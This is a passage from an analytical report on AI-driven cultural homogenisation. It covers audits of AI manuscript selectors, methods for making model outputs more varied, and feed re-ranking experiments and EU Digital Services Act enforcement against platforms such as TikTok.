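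3. Ask three people to choose between the two versions of each pitch, without labels. They should be agents, editors or readers, and they should have to choose, as the selector does.
4. Subtract the share of AI choices among people from the selector's share, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap.
5. Pass the selector if the whole interval lies between −10 and +10 points.

The lower limit catches corrections that overshoot, as *Perplexity Trap*'s did on scientific papers. Ten points is a judgement, and a hiring regulator might want five. Of the six gaps measured for products, papers and films, only the one for GPT-3.5's film summaries would have passed with this many pairs.

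The sample size depends on how much the gap varies between pairs. A cautious assumption is a standard deviation of 58 points. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 58 / √400, or 2.9 points, and the interval extends 4.8 points on either side of the measured gap. A selector therefore passes if its measured gap is within about 5.2 points of zero. A selector with no preference would pass 93% of the time, and one with a true gap of 10 points would pass 5%.

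A selector that always picked the first pitch would score 50% and might pass. So the auditor should repeat the calculation using only the pairs where the selector gave the same answer in both orders, and require the selector to pass both calculations. If order decides 40% of pairs, as it did in the median run that Žatuchin examined, 240 pairs remain. A fair selector would then pass the second calculation only about 70% of the time, so its developer has a reason to fix the order problem first.

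Invalid answers can also distort the result. Žatuchin found three runs of one test in which GPT-3.5 judged film summaries by GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose the AI summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time in runs with 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers out of 500, respectively. Limiting invalid answers to 5% and repeating the full test would reveal this kind of instability.

The human judgements are cheap. Zhu and colleagues paid 42 to 60 cents for each comparison, which typically took three or four minutes. At 60 cents, 1,200 judgements would cost $720, plus the recruitment site's fees. Using publishing professionals instead, at $50 an hour, would cost about $4,000. Three weeks of a researcher's time would add $9,000 to $29,000, at the rates used earlier to convert budgets into people. The model's own answers would add very little, so the whole audit would cost roughly $10,000 to $33,000.

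The auditor should keep the pitches secret, because a developer who had them could train the selector to pass. The agency should repeat the test whenever its vendor changes the model. Later audits can reuse the same pitches and human judgements, so each would take days rather than weeks.

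## Remedies for models that converge on the same outputs

A literary agency's shortlisting tool could pass that audit even if a hundred of the novels submitted to it used the same plot device, such as a letter found behind the wallpaper. A remedy for convergent bias has to make AI-assisted work more varied, and its success is hard to check because sameness only becomes visible when many works are compared.

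### How researchers measure sameness

Most studies measure how similar two texts are by turning each into a list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity of the lists. Texts with the same meaning score close to 1 and unrelated texts close to 0. *Artificial Hivemind* applied this method to 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, which 25 models each answered 50 times. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

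To find out how much of this similarity comes from answering the same request, Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that responded to one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. A score of 0.75 between two companies' models is therefore little evidence that their answers share an idea.

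Counting ideas is more informative. Schaeffer and colleagues used a language model to label what time was compared to in 750 metaphors written by 15 models. A river appeared in 81% of them, and the next most common comparison, a sculptor, in 18%. The concentration is strong, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how often they would do so given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A usable baseline would need writers working under supervision, or texts from before chatbots.

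*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which essays by people added roughly two to eight times as much variety to the whole collection as essays by GPT-4.

Most culture will come from a mixture of people who use AI and people who don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use the same AI, then

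diversity = (1 − x)² × difference between two unaided works + x² × difference between two AI-assisted works + 2x(1 − x) × difference between one of each

Suppose two novels by unaided writers differ by 1 on average, two novels by AI users differ by 0.4, and a novel of each kind differ by 0.9. If half of all writers use the AI, diversity, meaning the average difference between two randomly chosen novels, falls from 1 to 0.8. If all of them use it, diversity falls to 0.4. The second half of adopters reduces diversity twice as much as the first, so measurements made while adoption is low will understate the eventual loss. Diversity can even rise at first. If a novel of each kind differed by 1.1 instead of 0.9, diversity would peak when one in eight writers used the AI and drop below its starting level once more than one in four did.

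Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of working on four scientific puzzles and four very short stories, with 50 works for each combination. Copying the AI's answer raised quality the most and saved the most effort, but it cut diversity the most. Works that combined human and AI effort were more varied than copied ones, but less varied than unaided ones.

### Evidence for and against a slide into sameness

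The most dramatic convergence comes from a loop without people. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) reports an experiment that connected an image generator to a model that describes images. Each description became the next prompt, and the cycle ran 100 times. One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a crisis and ended with a luxurious red room.

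Across 700 runs, the final descriptions fell into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors and palaces. Making the descriptions more random changed the size of each step but not where the runs ended up. Other pairs of models also converged, and the choice of describing model affected the drift far more than the choice of image generator.

The 12 groups make the outputs look slightly more alike than they are, because some groups are broad, such as one that covers both landscapes and animals. The experiment had no human chain for comparison, although Hintze and colleagues note that stories retold from memory by one person after another also drift towards the familiar. Few artists work in such chains, so the result is mainly a warning about production lines in which AI systems pass work to one another.

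Other evidence suggests that exposure to AI ideas can make people's ideas more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people to invent a use for an everyday object, such as a tyre, after reading ideas from earlier participants and, in some groups, from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced more varied ideas than groups that saw none, and the variety grew faster. Their individual ideas were no more creative.

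Participants in this experiment only read the AI ideas and still had to think of their own, whereas Nguyen's participants wrote with the AI's help. The AI ideas also came from outside the chain of participants, so they may have supplied fresh material. The study used GPT-3.5 and one-line answers, so it is weak evidence about novels written with today's models, but it is still a good reason not to assume that every contact with AI narrows culture.

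*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that writers moved away from the AI's first suggestions as they kept working with it, and recovered much of the lost diversity, but not all.

### Why training narrows a model

After its initial training, a language model can produce much of the wide range of text it was trained on. In post-training, developers then train it to give the kind of answers that people or other models rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better. Among 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked equally correct, they found that raters still judged the more predictable answers more helpful.

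Under a standard model of post-training, this taste changes how often a model gives each of several equally good answers:

new share ∝ (original share)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a model would originally have suggested a hidden letter 50% of the time, a secret sibling 30% and a ghost 20%. If α equals β, γ is 2, and squaring these shares and rescaling them to total 100% gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. A stronger taste for typical text would leave almost only hidden letters.

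Rival companies' models may converge partly because they learned from similar text, which gave them similar estimates of what is typical, and because raters everywhere then reward typical answers.

Some of the variety missing from a model's outputs is still in the model. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that post-trained models keep giving one answer when asked to draw at random, yet can describe the correct distribution of answers when asked for it. A better prompt may be enough to recover this variety.

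### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. When asked for one story, a model gives the most typical one. Verbalized sampling gets a range of stories closer to what the model learned before post-training, and users can ask for only the unlikely ones. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a plain request did, and human ratings rose by 25.7%. Larger models gained more, but quality fell if the model had to produce too many answers at once.

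Asking a model for probabilities along with its list of answers may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured how much of the range of possible answers models covered when they could give up to 50. GPT-4o covered 90% after a plain request for all the answers and 84% with verbalized sampling, while a small Llama model covered 89% and 90%. The test used simple questions with many answers, not stories, but the results suggest that most of the benefit comes from asking for a list, which an author can do today at no cost.

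A provider could also reword requests before they reach the model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. One measure of the spread of answers more than tripled, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. Much of the gain may therefore be the same ideas in different words. Rewording also widened the range of each model's answers more than it separated different models' typical answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether rewording made the answers worse.

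*Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a writing tool that steers away from phrases AI models tend to have in common. The tool raised diversity by 85% to 167%. In a trial with 16 regular AI users, 11 were willing to use its strongest version for several kinds of task, compared with 3 for ordinary output, and they rated its writing as more coherent. Because the trial was so small, it shows only that more varied output doesn't have to deter users.

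Changing how a model picks its next word has worked less well. *Artificial Hivemind* tried min-p sampling, which was designed to increase variety, but the answers stayed very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the human evaluations by min-p's inventors show no gain in diversity either, so this failure is weak evidence about other methods.

### Rewarding variety in training

Developers can also change which answers a model is rewarded for in post-training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes Darling, a method that scores a group of answers on their quality and on how much they differ in meaning. On five tests of creative writing and instruction following, models trained with Darling gave better and more novel answers than models trained for quality alone. Darling also improved results in competition mathematics, apparently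 because a model that tries more approaches finds more that work.

A second method, DQO, puts the similarities between answers in a matrix and rewards a large determinant, which measures how much space the answers span. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so near-copies with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.19, and quite different answers with a similarity of 0.5 score 0.75. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that DQO produces much more varied answers without a loss of quality. However, the quality scores come from the reward used in training, so they could favor typical text.

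*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes several other methods with the same goal. DivPO keeps good but rare answers when it selects training examples, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

More variety is not always better. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' outputs are already more varied than the texts they should resemble, and that further training can move a model towards the target whether its outputs vary too much or too little. This suggests that a sensible aim for developers is to match the variety of a collection of human work from before chatbots.

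All these methods work on one model at a time. If two companies used the same reward, their chatbots might offer the same wide range of subplots and so still resemble each other. Books as a whole would still become more varied, because different authors would receive different suggestions. Developers rarely publish the rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell whether any commercial model was trained this way.

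### Prompting a model to answer from a given culture

AI models also converge on particular values, mostly those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Much of the cultural-alignment research counted earlier tries to correct this, and the simplest method is to name a country in the prompt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an earlier finding that naming a country brought later GPT models closer to survey answers in 71% to 81% of countries, though a Western default remained. These percentages don't measure how much closer the models came.

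*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of the change by putting 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 countries. The table, calculated from the paper's results, shows what share of the gap between a model's usual answers and people's answers each kind of prompt closed. A negative figure means the gap grew.

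| Model | Question in the local language | User is from the country | Model plays a person from the country | Model predicts a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Asking in the local language hardly helped, and it made Qwen's answers worse. A chatbot that knows where its user lives is much like the models in the second column, where the gap shrank by at most 10%. Asking models to predict what a local person would say worked better for three of the four, but an author in Cairo wants a collaborator rather than a prediction of local opinion. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the prediction questions.

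No prompt could have closed the whole gap, because each model gave one answer to each question while people in any country disagree. If half of Kenyans choose one option and half another, a single answer misses half of them. A chatbot that gave every Kenyan author the average Kenyan view would make Kenyan books differ from Mexican ones but resemble each other more. Wedgwood and colleagues cite evidence that prompts of this kind can produce stereotyped reasoning.

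### Training on several value systems

Post-training usually combines everyone's ratings into one reward, which favours answers that nobody dislikes. For example, one group of readers might rate a ghost story 9 out of 10 and a story about a hidden letter 6, while another group rates them 1 and 6. The hidden-letter story has the higher average, 6 to 5, so the model learns to write that kind of story for both groups. With a separate reward for each group, it would write ghost stories for the first.

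There is evidence that a single reward loses this kind of disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 human ratings per example and found that reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well where people disagreed about answers of similar quality. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not fix this, because the ratings would still be averaged.

The best-known attempt to broaden a model's values still averaged people's views. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on those with wide support. This model showed less social bias than a comparison model and did equally well on language and mathematics. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. But because a principle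 needed wide support to be included, the process still produced a single set of values, though one with a better claim to legitimacy.

Sahoo would go further and let citizens' assemblies set binding rules, which would differ between cultural communities whose values conflict. Outside auditors would check the cultural make-up of training data, and developers would have to correct shortfalls. Communities could also refuse to let companies train on their material. These powers could work against each other, because a community that withdrew its songs and stories would be less well represented in the training data. Sahoo's proposals are untested, and nobody has shown how separate rewards would affect the quality of a large commercial model.

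### National and community models

Countries and communities can also build their own models. Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025. It was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40% of its training data was not in English. AI Singapore, a government programme, develops SEA-LION for the languages of south-east Asia. Both models are available, but they are smaller than the leading commercial models and may write less well.

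Models from different countries can still produce similar outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* found an average similarity of 0.81 between DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, near the top of the range. Shared data, or training on other models' output, might explain this. AI Singapore built later versions of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, which saved a lot of money but also carried over those models' tendencies. A community model with its own data and raters would probably add more variety than a commercial model adapted for local use.

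A national model with few users would also barely change a country's overall diversity, even if its outputs were truly different. If 2% of the country's authors used it, it would affect only about 4% of the possible pairs of books. It would have much more effect if schools or public broadcasters adopted it for everyone.

Writing software could get some of the benefit by assigning different authors to different existing models. Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing models and personas, along with closer back-and-forth between writer and AI, helped preserve diversity. In a small example from *ACVA-Bench* (2026), the image generator GPT-Image-2 drew marriage three times and repeatedly used rings and hearts, while another model chose something else. Three pictures are only an illustration, but a designer with access to both models would have had a choice.

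### Keeping human-made work in training data

When models train on AI output, rare ideas disappear first. If an idea occurs in one text in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of not including it, and a model trained only on that sample won't learn it. The same loss can happen in each round of training.

Including human work in the training data for each round prevents much of the damage. In 2024 Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models kept degrading when AI output replaced the original data, but not when it was added to that data. Archives from before chatbots are the safest source of human work, and provenance labels could help identify newer human work. Automatic filters need care, because a language model that scores texts for quality may discard the human ones.

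Training on clean, human-made data limits how much retraining adds to convergence but does not remove the cause. Hintze and colleagues saw images converge even though the models learned nothing new during the experiment. The News Minute's *AI-induced cultural stagnation is no longer speculation*, a commentary on their study, concludes that retraining would strengthen convergence but is not its source. Clean data should not lower quality, though, and developers already pay for human writing. OpenAI, for example, has licensed articles from the *Financial Times* and News Corp.

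### Defaults and developers' incentives

Most of these gains come from tests in which a researcher chose the prompt or the training. In ordinary use, people tend to take the chatbot's first answer. Nguyen's results explain this, since copying took the least effort and gave the best quality, leaving individual authors no reason to do anything else. People who read many books lose variety as a result, but no author can see that loss.

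The same arithmetic shows how much a default matters. Suppose ordinary answers have a diversity of 0.4, answers from a "more varied" setting have a diversity of 0.8, and an ordinary answer differs from a varied one by 0.7. If 10% of users turn the setting on, diversity rises only to 0.46. If the developer makes it the default and everyone leaves it on, diversity reaches 0.8. The image generator Midjourney has long had a "chaos" setting that makes its pictures more varied, but it is set to zero by default.

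Even if a chatbot offers varied suggestions by default, users may choose similar ones. If it offers five subplots and most authors pick the most familiar, their books will still converge. Authors would probably choose more varied subplots if they saw the options in a random order or saw different sets of five.

Developers have little reason to give up consistency. A company that uses a chatbot to answer customers wants it to answer the same question the same way, and users who compare two answers side by side may pick the more typical one, as paid raters do. But a developer could vary only the answers to open-ended requests, which are common. Of the short requests to GPT-4 that *Artificial Hivemind* sorted, 26,070 were open-ended and 8,817 had a single answer.

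Developers will probably keep human work in their training data without being asked, because poor data makes a worse product. They may also adopt rewards for diversity, if the improvement in mathematics holds up in larger models. Makers of creative tools already have a reason to offer several options, since users like to choose. A grant for any of these would mostly pay for work that companies would do anyway.

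AI companies are much less likely to make their models differ from those of rivals, maintain separate rewards for small communities, or make varied answers the default in a general chatbot. Each of these steps costs money or risks complaints, and mainly benefits people who aren't the company's customers. Outside funding or a legal requirement could change this.

A cheap first step would be to test a chatbot that offers varied options unless the writer turns them off. Researchers could compare it with an ordinary chatbot and with no AI, asking supervised writers for 50 very short stories on each of four tasks in each condition, or 600 stories in total. At ten minutes per story and the £10 an hour that Nguyen and colleagues paid, the writing would cost about £1,000, plus supervision and ratings. The stories written without AI would also supply the human baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues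 could not collect.

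## Changing how recommender systems rank content

Even if chatbots gave every author different suggestions, recommenders would still determine which of the resulting books, songs and videos most people came across. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a reason to promote whatever keeps them there. Changing what its recommender ranks for would weaken commercial pressure directly. Researchers have tried this on the feeds of tens of thousands of people, and the EU has begun to demand it from TikTok, but almost all the evidence so far concerns politics and mental health.

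### What an engagement-ranked feed optimises

An engagement-ranked feed predicts how a user will react to each item and puts the items with the strongest predicted reactions at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, note that in April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of reaction, such as reposting, replying or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The ranker then adds the predictions together:

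score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The code that Twitter published in spring 2023 gave a reply a weight of 13.5 and a like a weight of 0.5. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of liking a thoughtful review of a hotel novel and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The review scores 0.12 from those two reactions. A sneering review with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.43, but the score doesn't measure whether the reader was glad to have seen either review.

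This kind of ranking also favors anyone who can post many versions of something. Suppose a novelist makes one careful trailer for her book, while a content firm uses AI to make 100 trailers that are on average one standard deviation less engaging. If engagement follows a normal distribution, the best of the 100 is typically 2.5 standard deviations above their average, so it beats the novelist's by 1.5 standard deviations. With only ten trailers, the firm would win by about 0.5. The firm doesn't need to know in advance which trailer is good, because the platform tests each one on a few viewers and spreads the winner.

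AI makes this strategy cheap, and it works even if the recommender has no preference for AI-made items. An audit for such a preference would therefore miss it. The advantage depends on how much the attempts vary. If the AI trailers varied half as much as human ones, the best of 100 would win by only a quarter of a standard deviation. Remedies for convergent bias, which aim to make chatbots' outputs more varied, could therefore make bulk testing more profitable.

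### What users say they want

A person can click on something and still wish the feed had shown something else. To compare what engagement ranking shows people with what they want to see, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the top ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

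The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. People valued the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations less than the political posts in the chronological feed, but across all posts they slightly preferred the ranked ones, by 0.06. The ranking therefore probably served people somewhat better outside politics. This is a reason for caution in applying the political result to cultural material, since engagement and considered preference may conflict less over songs than over elections.

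Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten posts, out of about twenty, that each person said they most wanted. It contained less anger and more happiness, but also fewer posts from the other political side, while hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A music or book feed built this way might likewise give people more of what they already know. The pool of posts was very small, and engagement ranking had chosen half of it, so a platform that ranked its full stock by stated preference might get different results.

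Stated preferences are closer than clicks to what people would endorse, even though the feed has already influenced them.

### Experiments on working feeds

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when Meta let outside academics change the feeds of consenting users. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, from the same project, describes an experiment in which 23,377 Facebook users saw about a third less content from sources that shared their politics.

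Academics can also work without a platform's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Other researchers use a browser extension that intercepts the data that fills a feed, so that they can reorder the posts before the user sees them (*Reranking Social Media Feeds*, 2024). The extension works only on websites, not in phone apps, and researchers have limited access to the other posts that the platform could have shown.

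*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used such an extension with 1,256 users of X. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of content, such as partisan hostility and support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts down in some people's feeds and added them to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

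*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest experiment, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people in six groups. Five rankers each changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of one group, and the sixth group kept its normal feeds. Two rankers moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, the fourth replaced them with posts that a language model expected both parties to value, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources. Three of the designs won a peer-reviewed competition. Google's Jigsaw unit helped fund the other two, which used its software to score posts.

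| Change to the feed | What people saw | Time or engagement | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram: chronological, 3 months | More political and more untrustworthy content | Much less time | No detectable change |
| Facebook: a third less from like-minded sources | More from opposing sources, less incivility | Not covered here | No detectable change on eight measures |
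| X: algorithm switched on, 7 weeks | More conservative content, less from traditional media | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations | Policy and news views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X: algorithm switched off, 7 weeks | The reverse | No significant change | No detectable change |
| X: hostile posts moved down, 7 days | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | Little or no change | Feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer out of 100 |
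| Facebook, Reddit and X: five new rankers, 6 months | More constructive posts or more news, depending on the ranker | Small changes in both directions | Gap in warmth between the two parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

### Effects on what people see

Every experiment changed what people saw, often by a lot, but simpler feeds were not always better. The journalist Kelly (2023) reports in *Chronological feeds won't fix platform polarization* that the chronological feed raised political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. The second increase started from a small base, because such sources made up only about 3% of what Facebook users normally saw.

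Chronological order could also be a poor remedy for cultural drift because it rewards accounts that post often, and AI lets people post as often as they like. Users can unfollow accounts that post too much, but human artists who post once a month would still sink below accounts that post hourly.

### Effects on time spent

Whether a platform would accept the change depends on how it affects time spent. Fortune (2023) reports that people whose Facebook or Instagram feeds were no longer ranked by an algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. If only one platform gave up engagement ranking, it could lose users to rivals that kept it, and the overall mix of culture those users see might hardly improve. A rule covering all large platforms would avoid most of this problem.

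Reordering a feed reduces engagement much less than abolishing the ranking does. Piccardi and colleagues at first found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder, the published version of their study found that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked slightly fewer posts. The rankers that Stray and colleagues tested reduced daily use by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. X's own ranking was evidently not maximising time on its website, so at least one platform could change its ranking without people spending less time there.

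Participants reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds overall, mostly because of the rankers that added news or stereotype-defying posts, which came from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The ranker that moved good posts up and toxic ones down reduced hostility between parties about as much as adding news did, without a significant fall in reported experience. A cultural remedy that reorders works people might already have come across is therefore likely to annoy them less than one that inserts worthy but unfamiliar works.

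### Effects on attitudes

The two extension experiments found changes in attitudes and the Meta experiments found none, but these results may not conflict. The Meta experiments could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, and the average effect that Stray and colleagues found was 0.027, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 51st. An effect that small could have been present on Facebook in 2020 and gone undetected.

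Chance might also explain the newer result. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and if the rankers had no effect, ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Still, all five rankers moved hostility between parties in the same direction, and the change was similar in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found, so a small real effect seems more likely than none. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for political violence.

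The experiment on X suggests that a ranking can keep affecting people after it is switched off. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative views on policy and current events, and became more likely to follow conservative accounts (11.7% against 8.0%). People who moved the other way kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm, and their views didn't shift back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is why switching an algorithm off appears to have no effect. However, the two groups differed from the start, because people on the chronological feed had earlier chosen to leave the default.

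If tastes in music or stories work like this, changing a recommender after years of use would undo little of the drift the recommender had already caused. The same change would have more effect on new users, new platforms and new kinds of AI-made content.

### What EU law requires of recommenders

The Digital Services Act puts the heaviest duties on very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, including through their recommenders. Article 40 gives researchers access to platform data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for data that isn't public. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual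 turnover for breaking these rules.

Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) cites a Commission official who told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok users choose the feed without profiling. Even if that feed eliminated drift for those users, it would reduce drift across TikTok by only about 0.2%. Much depends on what the alternative offers. On X, 24% of the American participants were already using the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they had picked. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so it still ranks by engagement, but by everyone's rather than the individual user's. If many people switched to it, they might all see the same videos, making culture less varied.

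The risk-assessment duty could do more, because it applies to the default feed. Its list of risks covers illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and civic debate, public health, children and well-being, but not loss of cultural variety. A campaigner could argue that such a loss harms a listed right, such as freedom and pluralism of the media, but the Commission hasn't yet brought a case on that basis.

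### The enforcement record

The first fine came in December 2025, after a two-year process (Alaphilippe 2026, *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*). Two larger fines followed, both against online marketplaces (Mondaq, *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers*). The table also includes the Commission's main preliminary findings on design and ranking, which it can still withdraw or change.

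| Date | Company | What the Commission objected to | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive, limits on researchers' access to public data | €120 million fine |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive features such as infinite scroll and autoplay | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products | €200 million fine |
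| July 2026 | AliExpress | Poor assessment and control of illegal products | €550 million fine |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | How the For You feed ranks videos | Preliminary finding |

Only the AliExpress fine concerned a recommender. Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* explains that the company overlooked how its recommender and advertising systems promoted illegal products. The Commission ran its own tests of the site and used the results as evidence. It also criticised AliExpress for relying on a single measure that did not show whether illegal listings were appearing. Regulators could do the same for culture by testing feeds themselves and rejecting a platform's claim that its feed is varied if the claim rests on a weak measure.

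The newest case is the most relevant to commercial pressure. On 6 November 2026 the Commission told TikTok that its For You feed can draw users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Khaleej Times, lists the suggested changes: rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose videos, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly. A senior official admitted that the EU was targeting the engagement-based business model. Politico, as quoted by Infobae, says that Brussels had never before treated engagement-based recommendation as an infringement.

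TikTok calls the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they distort how its platform works, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can now see the evidence, reply, and offer changes to avoid a fine. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view of TikTok's ranking. It hasn't yet fined TikTok for anything.

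Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, notes that the Commission generally keeps its evidence in these cases confidential, and that the decision against X became public only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. A group preparing a complaint about cultural content would therefore have few examples of what evidence has been enough.

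The TikTok case may do more about cultural drift than a case about culture would. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to rank videos, the change would affect songs and stories as well as videos about weight loss. The Commission wants TikTok to run regular tests, and campaigners could ask it to require that the tests also measure the variety of what people see and the share of it that AI made. Few regulatory staff examine how recommenders rank ordinary content, so this might well be the first such request.

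### How far the results apply to culture

None of the experiments measured musical taste, the variety of stories people read, or whether a person or an AI had made an item. The Meta experiments ended two years before ChatGPT appeared. They do show that re-ranking quickly changes what people see. This matters more for culture than for politics, because seeing fewer hostile posts may not change how someone votes, but being offered different songs changes what they hear.

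The experiments are least informative about how creators would respond. Each one changed some users' feeds while everyone else's stayed the same, so creators had no reason to make different posts. Commercial pressure works largely through creators, as when an editor wants a drowning in chapter one because such books spread. Stray and colleagues think that creators' responses could matter even more than the direct effects on users. If so, the experiments understate the effects of a platform-wide change, whether good or bad. Creators might write more thoughtful stories, or they might learn to mass-produce whatever the new ranker scored as thoughtful.

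Several of the new rankers use language models to judge posts, and nobody has tested whether those models score AI-written posts higher. If they do, a ranker meant to reduce commercial pressure could increase machine preference, another driver of drift. Any version built for cultural goals should therefore first pass the kind of audit described for a literary agency's shortlisting tool.

### What a trial with cultural outcomes would need

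Stray and colleagues may already have some of the evidence. They recorded the 196 million items their participants saw over six months, along with 84 million likes, shares and other actions. If the consent forms allow it, they could check whether any of the rankers changed the variety of non-political posts or the proportion that look AI-made. The data come from Facebook, Reddit and X, where most people don't find novels or music, but the analysis would need no new participants.

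A new trial on a music, video or fiction service should compare the usual ranking with one based on what people say they want. Asking users a week later whether they were glad to have seen something would give a better signal than asking at once. The trial should measure how varied each person's feed is, how much different people's feeds resemble one another, and what share of the content is AI-made. It should also measure taste outside the feed by having people choose between unlabelled songs or stories before the trial, at the end, and some months after the old ranking returns. The last measurement would show whether changes in taste persist, as changes in the accounts people followed did on X.

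The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of finding an effect of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level,

people per group = 15.7 / d²

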